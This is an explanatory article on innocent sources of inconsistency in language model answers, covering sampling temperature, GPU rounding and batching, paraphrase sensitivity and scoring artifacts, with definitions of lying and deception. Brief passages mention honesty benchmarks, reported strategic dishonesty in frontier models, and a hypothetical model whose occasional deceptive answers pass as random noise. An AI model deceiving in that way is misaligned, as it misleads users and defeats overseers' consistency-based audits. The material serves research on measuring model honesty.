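# Innocent sources of inconsistency in language model outputs

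## What an inconsistent answer is, and when it is innocent

A language model is a computer program that writes text, one short piece at a time, by following patterns learned from a very large body of human writing. Most people use these models through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask them factual questions much as they would consult an encyclopedia. Unlike an encyclopedia, a language model may give one answer now and an incompatible answer to the same question a minute later.

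In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, in May 2025. They told the model to give just the day and month, and to answer only if it knew. Its answers on three attempts were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

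A person has one birthday, so we know without checking that at least two of the three answers are false. The answers alone could be explained in several ways. The model might be lying, meaning that it has the right date and withholds it. It might be guessing, based only on what birthdays generally look like. It might have made a slip, giving a wrong date when the right one was available. It might have read the question differently each time, taking the name to belong to another person. Or it may have no settled view, in which case it makes no sense to ask which date it "really" believes.

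Kalai and colleagues explain the birthdays as guesses, but missing information cannot account for every such case. They also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, where the answer, one, is visible in the question. DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, and two rival systems did no better, with answers as high as 6 and 7. Confident, plausible falsehoods of this kind are called hallucinations. They have become less common in the most advanced models but still occur, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

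### How a model produces an answer

The core of a model is its weights, a huge set of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. A user's question is called the prompt. The software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them to the model. The context is all the text the model receives, including the prompt, the developer's instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token that could come next. The software chooses one token from this distribution, appends it to the context, and repeats the computation until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

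The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product. For an answer made of tokens w₁, w₂, … wₙ after a context c,

P(answer | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, … wₙ₋₁).

Suppose that, after the birthday question, a model gives July a probability of 0.40, June 0.35 and January 0.25. The probability that two independent runs name the same month is then 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 0.35. The two answers therefore contradict each other about two times out of three, even though the model's weights, context and distribution are identical in both runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. In the formula, each token also depends on the ones already chosen, so an unlucky early choice can shape the rest of the answer.

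The model does not look anything up during this procedure unless its developer has connected it to a search engine or a database. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) explains that models depend heavily on their training data but do not access those data exactly.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a very large corpus of text and adjusts the weights until the model's probabilities approximate those of the corpus. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is true. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, often by rewarding answers that human raters or other models score highly. This turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and usually reduces the number of falsehoods.

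Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages nevertheless leave a model inclined to guess. Their argument about pre-training compares writing statements with marking them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors, and use the base model as the examiner: it passes a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold. The authors prove that

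err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of errors in what the model writes, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of statements it wrongly marks as valid or invalid. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies, and the paper argues that it is small after pre-training. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, so err_iiv approaches one half and the lower bound on err approaches 100 per cent. A related result for rare facts is that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

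Post-training could in principle teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. The guesses differ because a model with no pattern to follow spreads its probability over many dates, and one is chosen at random each time, so a single gap in its knowledge can produce three different birthdays.

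### Contradiction and harmless variation

A model is inconsistent when it gives answers that cannot all be true, or answers that differ although nothing relevant to the question has changed. A source of inconsistency is innocent if it involves no aim to make anyone believe something false.

Researchers who count contradictions have to apply a line like this in practice. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of computer-security advice, includes two answers to a user who asked whether a website is safe because its address begins with HTTPS. According to one answer, HTTPS guarantees encryption of the connection and proof that the site owns its domain name. According to the other, HTTPS means only that the connection is encrypted. The answers contradict each other because of the word "only"; without it, the second would merely be less complete. The second answer used the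 word loosely, since a few lines later it also credits HTTPS with protection against tampering. In another case from the study, two answers about Linux file permissions recommended identical defaults, but one added stricter settings for private files. The study classes this as a difference in specificity. Both answers are correct, but a user with private files would act differently on each.

The same study put 270 real users' requests for advice to five models, ten times each, and scored how far the ten answers supported one another. The share of requests that passed ranged from 89.6 per cent for Qwen 3 to 97.4 per cent for Llama 4. A request could also fail because its answers differed in specificity, so the failure rate is not a rate of contradiction. Consistency is not a sign of quality either, because a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. Llama 4, the most consistent of the five,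 had the lowest average score for the quality of its advice, 6.71 out of 10 against 8.67 for GPT 5.5.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a language model judges repeated answers. The judge must treat two answers as inconsistent only if a claim, stance, decision or value in one is logically incompatible with the other, and it must put mutually compatible answers in a single group. Answers that differ only in wording or emphasis therefore count as consistent.

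Time is another source of harmless variation. "The tallest building in the world is Taipei 101" was true in 2006, and "The tallest building in the world is the Burj Khalifa" was true in 2012. The sentences seem contradictory only if the reader assumes they describe the same time. But if a user asks about the present day and the model gives both answers, it is contradicting itself.

### Truthfulness, honesty, lying and deception

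Whether a contradiction is evidence about honesty depends on what honesty means. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls speakers truthful if their statements are true, and honest if they believe their own statements, so a sincere speaker with false beliefs is honest but untruthful. These terms are not always used this way, which causes some confusion. The AI company Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), uses "truthful" to mean sincerely asserting only what one believes to be true, which is honesty under the definition above.

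A false statement is not necessarily a lie. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement itself need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, so he is lying, even though the comrade turns out to be there. Some AI research defines lies differently. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for instance, treats them as untruths told by a speaker who knows the correct answer.

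*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. A true statement can deceive in this sense. For example, John might ask Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she might reply that he has been ill for two weeks. If she saw him last night, she may deceive John even though her reply is true. A lie that nobody believes is not deception, because it causes no false belief.

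All these definitions assume that the speaker has beliefs, and it is disputed whether language models do. *Truthful AI* (2021) suggests ascribing beliefs to a system when they predict its behaviour where it acts competently and correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. A similar working definition of belief is a state that predicts how the model answers questions about a claim across many contexts. For systems where it is unclear whether even these definitions apply, *Truthful AI* proposes that an AI "lie" is a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. Three random birthdays would not be lies under this definition, because they benefit nobody.

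*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence in cases where techniques for reading a model's internal workings can suggest what the model assesses as true or false. In those cases, dishonesty is asserting something contrary to that assessment, and incompetence is failing to form an accurate one. For example, a model that asserts "15 June" is dishonest if it internally rates that date as false, and incompetent if it wrongly rates it as true.

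A slip is hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose a model's internal state favours the right date, but the random choice of a token produces a different one. The assertion contradicts the model's assessment, so it is dishonest by the wording of the scheme. But nothing in the process aimed at a false belief, so it is not a lie on the traditional definition. Rival accounts of honesty disagree about such cases, but the slip is easily classed as a failure of competence in a broader sense, meaning the ability to reach and give correct answers reliably, whatever one's intentions.

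*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) treats dishonesty as a kind of software defect, an "honesty bug", in which a model that is supposed to report faithfully makes an explicit claim against its own judgement at the time. Because a model's judgement can change while it reasons, the paper compares the model's final claim with the judgement it holds when making that claim. On this definition, two contradictory answers can both be honest, provided that the judgement changed between them.

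### Why the cause matters

People catch liars by their contradictions, and researchers test AI systems the same way. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact. They then ask about the same fact neutrally to establish what the model believes, and count a lie when the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral one. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI systems should follow, proposes auditing honesty by checking whether answers stay consistent when prompts are adversarially reworded.

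Such a comparison is only as reliable as the grounds for thinking that the model had a stable view to contradict. Without those grounds, an inconsistency with an innocent cause can lead to a false accusation. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) describes how GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that year, claimed that 9677 is not a prime number and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. The product is actually 9685, and in a separate session the same model denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. The paper's explanation is that the model had already given the wrong answer and then produced the false multiplication to justify it, although the contradiction makes it look as if the model said something it knew to be false.

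Ren and colleagues guard against accusations of this sort by asking the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, adding two indirect questions. If the neutral answers disagree, they record that the model has "no belief" and do not count a lie. This method could miss a model that also lied occasionally in reply to the neutral questions. Attributing every contradiction to chance could miss more lies, and the Singapore document reports incidents of strategic dishonesty in recent frontier systems.

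A model can contradict itself without aiming to mislead anyone. This can result from random token sampling, hardware rounding, a change of wording, uneven recall, facts learned in only one direction, confusion about dates, drift over a long conversation, or inconsistent internal representations. The question is whether any of these causes counts against a model's honesty or only against its competence.

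## Asking the same question many times: sampling and rounding errors

The simplest test for inconsistency is to send one model the same prompt many times and count how often the answers differ. The prompt and the rest of the context stay fixed, so differences can't come from changed wording or earlier turns of the conversation. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) likens this design to test–retest reliability in psychology, which measures whether a person gets the same result when taking the same test twice. In a typical example, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) put 15 questions about bird flu to each of the two models 30 times, for a total of 900 answers.

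A few runs can miss much of the variation. If a model departs from its usual answer with probability q on each run, the chance that five runs show no departure is (1 − q)⁵, which is still 5 per cent when q is 0.45. For this reason, *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), which sent each prompt to commercial models five times a day, treats five identical answers as evidence only against change rates above 45 per cent. Thirty identical answers would lower that limit to about 10 per cent.

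### How temperature spreads the answers

For every token that could come next, a model computes a score, known as a logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where z_i is the score for option i and T is the temperature. The sum runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to one.

If a model gives three options scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two independent draws agree with probability 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09², or about 0.51, so they disagree about 49 per cent of the time. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles every score, the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and disagreement falls to about 23 per cent. A rate of disagreement therefore describes a model at a particular temperature. In this example, a developer could roughly halve it by lowering the temperature,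 without changing the model's original scores.

The formula is undefined at T = 0, which would mean dividing by zero, but the top option's probability approaches one as T approaches zero. Software treats "temperature zero" as an instruction to pick the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

An early token can determine the rest of an answer. If a model starts its reply to a yes-or-no question with "No", the explanation that follows will probably support "No", because explanations in the training text usually support the verdict before them. This is how GPT-4 produced its false factorisation of 9677. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a stronger version of the effect in agents, which are systems that use a model to choose actions as well as words. A customer-support agent given the same complaint three times might ask a clarifying question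 the first time, look up the account the second time and recommend passing the case to a human the third time. Each action brings back different information, so the runs have different contexts after one step.

### How often repeated answers differ

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each question in a multiple-choice test of general knowledge ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, most models with up to 8 billion weights were consistent on 50 to 80 per cent of the questions, while three models with 50 to 80 billion weights reached 96 to 99 per cent. The weaker models became much less consistent at higher temperatures. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, was consistent on 53 per cent of questions at 0.3, 25 per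 cent at 0.7 and 11 per cent at 1.0.

The overall test score showed almost none of this inconsistency. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across the ten runs, even though its answers to nearly half the questions failed the consistency test. About as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Pinhanez and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models may have seen the test questions in training and memorised the answers, so the gap between small and large models should be interpreted with some caution.

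Newer models' answers also vary when the task is hard enough. On a logical reasoning task in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer to an identical prompt 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-mini and 64.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 25 solvable problems on every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them on all three of its runs. The uncertainty ranges for the two models' first-run scores overlapped, so a single run would not have distinguished them.

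Most of these figures come from researchers using a programming interface, and people who use a chat window may see more variation. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found higher agreement between repeated runs through the programming interface in 50 of 63 comparisons. The largest gap listed for GPT-5.4 was on a test of ambiguous pronouns, with 95.9 per cent agreement through the programming interface and 77.5 per cent in the chat window.

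### Why greedy decoding still varies

Even though greedy decoding involves no random draw, it often gives different answers to the same question because of the way computers round numbers.

A computer stores most numbers with a fixed count of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. This rounding can make the result of a longer sum depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first step, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines article by Horace He, gives both examples. It also reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders.

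A language model computes its scores from very long sums, and the order of addition can change between runs because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. The software picks the fastest way to divide up the sums for a batch of that size. With few requests, for instance, it may split one sum among several cores of a graphics processor (GPU) that would otherwise sit idle. No information passes from one user's request to another's, but the result is unpredictable to users because they cannot know how busy the server is. A common explanation is instead that GPUs split the work among many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order. Horace He argues that this is mostly wrong. He repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

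Later measurements support this account. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text through a model twice on its own and once in a batch. The two solo runs selected the same tokens in every valid experiment, while the batched run sometimes selected different ones.

The tiny rounding differences change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run with the same prompt and model, "have" had 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the two runs continued with different words.

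In his main experiment, He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of 11 May 1918. They first differed at the next token, on his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When He replaced the standard routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

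Queens is part of New York City, so the Feynman answers don't contradict each other where they first differ. The same mechanism could also produce a true word in one answer and a false one in another. Either way the cause is innocent, because the amount of other traffic on a server has nothing to do with what anyone should believe about Feynman.

### Where the flips fall, and how many there are

Rounding errors can change a model's probabilities without changing the text it produces. To capture these smaller effects, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, recorded the probabilities over 50 runs of each configuration, with four models on four kinds of processor. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1, although the underlying scores varied by similar amounts throughout. This is because, under the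 temperature formula at T = 1, a small change d in a token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 2.5 percentage points, and a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1 points. The pattern was similar across the models and processors, and across four sizes of one model, but each model ran on a single GPU and the largest had only 12 billion weights.

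Rounding errors have little effect when a model strongly favours one token, but they matter when the top tokens are almost equally probable. This is also true when sampling is switched on, because the errors shift the probabilities from which the software draws.

The two leading tokens are rarely close enough for a rounding error to flip the choice between them. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched with solo decoding on mathematics and programming tasks and found that the chosen token changed at 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of steps in five models. But an answer has many steps, so the chance of a flip somewhere in it is much higher. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, a small model flipped at 197 of roughly 30,000 steps, or about 0.65 per cent, and its answers averaged 119 tokens. If flips fall independently, an answer of that length has about a 54 per cent chance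 of containing at least one. In that test, 53.8 per cent of the answers did diverge.

The number format also matters. Many developers run models in a 16-bit format called BF16, which is fast but keeps few digits. Yuan and colleagues compared it with the more precise 32-bit format FP32, using four models and 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one small reasoning model (a model that writes out long intermediate thinking before it answers), more than 90 per cent of answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32. On a second set, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

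The 9.15-point variation is less serious than it looks because the second set has only 30 problems, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. On the first set, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Other work also suggests that most differences between runs don't change whether the answer is right. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in whether the answer was right in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases.

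Researchers disagree about the role of batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical disturbance barely changed between batches of 2 and 64. A finding from the last study may partly explain the disagreement. One model showed rounding differences at about 55 per cent of steps when the texts were 256 tokens long, but at none when they were 512 tokens long, because the software used the same order of addition at that length. A test of only the longer texts would have missed the problem.

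### Removing the variation

Every remedy requires extra time or computation. In He's speed test, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds, while the batch-invariant version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in FP32, which kept divergence below 3.4 per cent and used 34 per cent less memory than using FP32 throughout. Chu and colleagues recheck a token only when the top two scores are close, which made the output of two models fully repeatable while rechecking 15 to 19 per cent of steps.

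Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model itself. They fine-tuned small models with an added penalty,

max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the model's two highest scores and m is the lead they want the first to have. The penalty is zero once the lead exceeds m, so training pushes only on near-ties. They set m to twice a near-maximum estimate of the rounding disturbance, because rounding could lower the leading score and raise the runner-up at the same time.

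Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, the penalty cut the number of flips from 197 to 128 and the share of diverging answers from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy fell from 35.9 to 33.1 per cent. The remaining flips happened at the same gap sizes as before, because training a model does not change the hardware's rounding. The benefit did not carry over to programming tasks, and all the models trained this way had fewer than half a billion weights.

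In this experiment, the training made the model more consistent but less accurate. The penalty favours a clear lead for whichever token the model already ranks highest, whether or not it is correct. An earlier version favoured the correct token instead, but it made matters worse by lifting low-ranked tokens into new near-ties.

### The dispute over deterministic inference

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against removing the variation, on the grounds that a language model computes a distribution over answers and a single fixed answer hides the rest of it. With two possible answers, greedy decoding gives the same output whether the model assigns the more likely one a probability of 51% or 99%. Repeated sampling shows the difference, so some methods use the spread of answers to measure uncertainty.

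Joshi and colleagues are most concerned about safety testing. A model that produces a dangerous reply once in a thousand samples may never produce it under greedy decoding, so a tester who runs each prompt once will underestimate the risk to users whose software uses sampling. They also point to methods that sample several solutions to a problem and take the majority answer, which often does better than a single attempt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can bias a score. In a simple true-or-false example, lowering it from 1 to 0 moved the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. Greedy decoding can cause this bias because it turns a 60 per cent chance of a right answer into a certainty.

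People who need reproducible answers reply that some decisions should not depend on luck. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports a trial in which models each graded the same 23 students' homework five times. GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, gave 65.2 per cent of the students the same total every time. GPT-5 did so for only 13.0 per cent, and one student's total varied by 5 points. The version of GPT-5 in the trial did not accept a temperature below 1, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the setting, but a student whose mark changes can fairly complain in either case. Pinhanez and colleagues note that in many countries a company that gives two customers different answers to the same question may face claims of deception or discrimination. Thinking Machines argues that engineers should trace and fix unexplained variation rather than excuse it because models are probabilistic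 anyway.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Computers make their "random" draws with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a sampled answer is repeatable if the seed, weights, context and arithmetic all stay the same. A developer could therefore use batch-invariant arithmetic, vary the seed to see the full range of answers, and still reproduce any one of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues separate deliberate sampling from rounding noise, and accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging and some audits. Their argument is strong against judging a model by one greedy answer, but much weaker as a defence of rounding noise, which is a poor guide to a model's uncertainty. The 992-to-8 split in the Feynman experiment reflects the batches the server happened to run, so it does not mean that the model gave "Queens" a probability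 of 99 per cent.

Many users can't control the temperature. According to *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, two current OpenAI models and two of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reject any temperature setting, and Google's Gemini services accept the setting but ignore it. For these systems, the practical way to learn how much an answer varies is to ask the same question repeatedly.

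### What agreement across runs leaves open

Agreement between repeated answers does not by itself show that they are right. In the repetition trials at a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98 per cent of the questions, but it was consistently wrong on 18 per cent of all the questions. Lowering the temperature can make agreement a less reliable sign that an answer is right. At 1.0, Llama-3-8B was consistent on few questions, but 94 per cent of those consistent answers were right. At 0.3, it was consistent on nearly five times as many questions, but the share of consistent answers that were right fell to 81 per cent because the lower temperature had turned some weak preferences for wrong answers into steady ones.

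Disagreement between runs is also ambiguous. It may mean that the model has no reliable answer, as with the three birthdays, or that it gives the right answer a high probability and the software occasionally draws another. Disagreement could also have a cause that isn't innocent. If training had left a model with a one-in-ten chance of giving a deceptive answer, that answer would appear in about one run in ten and look like noise. Repeating the question would not expose a model that gave the same deceptive answer every time, because its answers would all agree.

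Repeating a question reveals even less about belief, because a belief should hold across many contexts and repetition tests only one. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave eight models forced choices between competing values at temperature zero. On identical prompts, the models repeated their choice 91.7 to 98.6 per cent of the time. When the same dilemma appeared in a different story, they changed their choice in 31 to 43 per cent of cases.

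## Asking the same question in different words

When *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* moved a dilemma into a different story, it changed the facts as well as the wording, and a person might reasonably choose differently in the new story. A stricter design keeps the question the same and changes only how it is worded or presented. Researchers replace words with synonyms, restructure the sentence, add a typo or an extra space, change the layout, or reorder multiple-choice options. The right answer stays the same, so a reliable model should give it every time.

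A test that asks the same questions in two wordings can be scored by comparing average accuracy or by comparing the answers to each question, and the results can differ completely. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in both wordings, getting only the first 50 right in one wording and only the last 50 right in the other. Its accuracy is 50 per cent both times, but its answer to every question has changed. Average accuracy shows how wording affects overall performance, but identifying contradictions requires comparing the answers to each question.

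*PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that read images as well as text, counts a flip when at least one paraphrase changes a model's yes-or-no answer. It leaves out replies that give no clear answer, such as "possibly" or "cannot determine". A change from "yes" to "possibly" makes the answer less certain but doesn't contradict it. A flip rate counted this way tends to rise with the number of paraphrases, because each one is another chance for the answer to change.

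### Early results

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which showed that pre-trained models often answered paraphrased factual queries inconsistently. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes three larger studies from 2024. Sclar and colleagues varied only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrases changed the models' rankings as well as their scores. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 Meta model with 70 billion weights. The gap was slightly smaller for the 7-billion-weight version.

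The order of the options matters too, though the reported effect is smaller. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, cites a study in which reordering the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2 to 3 per cent.

### Flips behind a steady score

Faghih and colleagues put factual and mathematical questions to 13 models, which answered with greedy decoding. They had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question and threw out any that shared 80 per cent or more of their words with the original. They kept a remaining paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked for exactly the same information and a second model found that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. Human annotators then looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92 to 98 per cent, depending on the dataset, asked the same thing.

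The results for GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested on factual questions, show how little the average reveals. The fourth column gives the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across wordings. The last column gives the share on which at least two wordings received different grades.

| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority across wordings | Original differs from majority | Any disagreement |
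|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, the grade changed on about one question in seven, but the score barely moved because the changes in each direction cancelled out. For Alibaba's small model Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA accuracy was identical on the two measures, although 23.1 per cent of the grades differed.

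These rates only approximate how often models contradict themselves. On the factual tests, graders marked each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model gives a wrong date in response to one wording and declines to answer another, its grade changes even though it hasn't contradicted itself. Two different wrong dates do contradict each other, but both are marked incorrect. The true rate of contradiction could therefore be lower or higher.

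Some of the flips may also be rounding noise. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* found a mismatch rate of at most 4.9 per cent for greedy runs with unchanged wording. GPT-4.1's rates in mathematics are no higher than that, but its 13.9 per cent on SimpleQA is well above it. The two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is rough.

### Sensitivity in stronger models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) included two more advanced systems, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers applied groups of small edits to six multiple-choice tests and recorded the largest drop in accuracy within each group. For Claude Opus 4.5, typos, spacing errors and similar damage to words lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on average, while paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively, but the researchers ran it with minimal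 thinking, which may understate its ability. They also warn that paraphrases written by a language model may use more standard language, and so make questions easier.

To separate hard questions from unstable ones, they split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question and P is the wording, then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

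The first term is large when the model gets some questions right in nearly every wording and others wrong in nearly every wording. The second is large when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. Suppose a model gets half the questions right in every wording, and gets each of the others right in half of its wordings. Its accuracy is 75 per cent and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The first term contributes 0.0625 and the second 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the variance.

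In the experiment, wording accounted for about half the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, which means any randomness in the answers counts as an effect of wording.

Two studies of decisions on newer models found much less inconsistency from rewording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave clinical dilemmas to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also repeated the identical prompt to measure how often the decision changed without any rewording, a control that most paraphrase studies lack. The flip rate under paraphrase did not differ detectably from that baseline (p = 0.58), and it rose sharply only when they reversed the ethical content of the case. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked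 four models what they would attend to first in various situations, and found no reliable shift on 262 paraphrased prompts. The second result concerns average rates of choice, so flips in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Neither study tested recall of obscure facts, where GPT-4.1 was least stable. A model may answer a medical dilemma in much the same way however the prompt describes it, but still give inconsistent answers about a date it recalls poorly.

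Thinking before answering does not reliably make models more consistent. Faghih and colleagues found that it helped the Qwen 3 models, though many answers still flipped. Three kinds of word damage lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.79 points without thinking and still by 2.38 points with it. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), where models scored a recorded attempt at a task against a written instruction, thinking made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrase but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

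### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Some apparent flips come from how researchers mark the answers. In one common method, the model never writes an answer. The software computes the probability the model gives to the text of each option and counts the highest as the model's choice. Another method searches the reply for an expected pattern, such as a letter in brackets, and marks the reply wrong if the pattern is missing.

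Both methods can penalise a model for how an answer is worded, because the probability a model assigns to a string of words depends on how common the phrasing is as well as on whether the statement is true. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a model that ranked the right answer to a physics question too low when it read "charge of -3", but picked it when it read "negative three charge". Under this kind of scoring, rewording the options of one English test turned 102 of a small model's wrong answers right and 149 of its right answers wrong.

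Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity is of this kind. They ran seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. With option-probability scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether Gemma-2's written answers meant the same as the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The rankings of four open models also became far more stable across templates.

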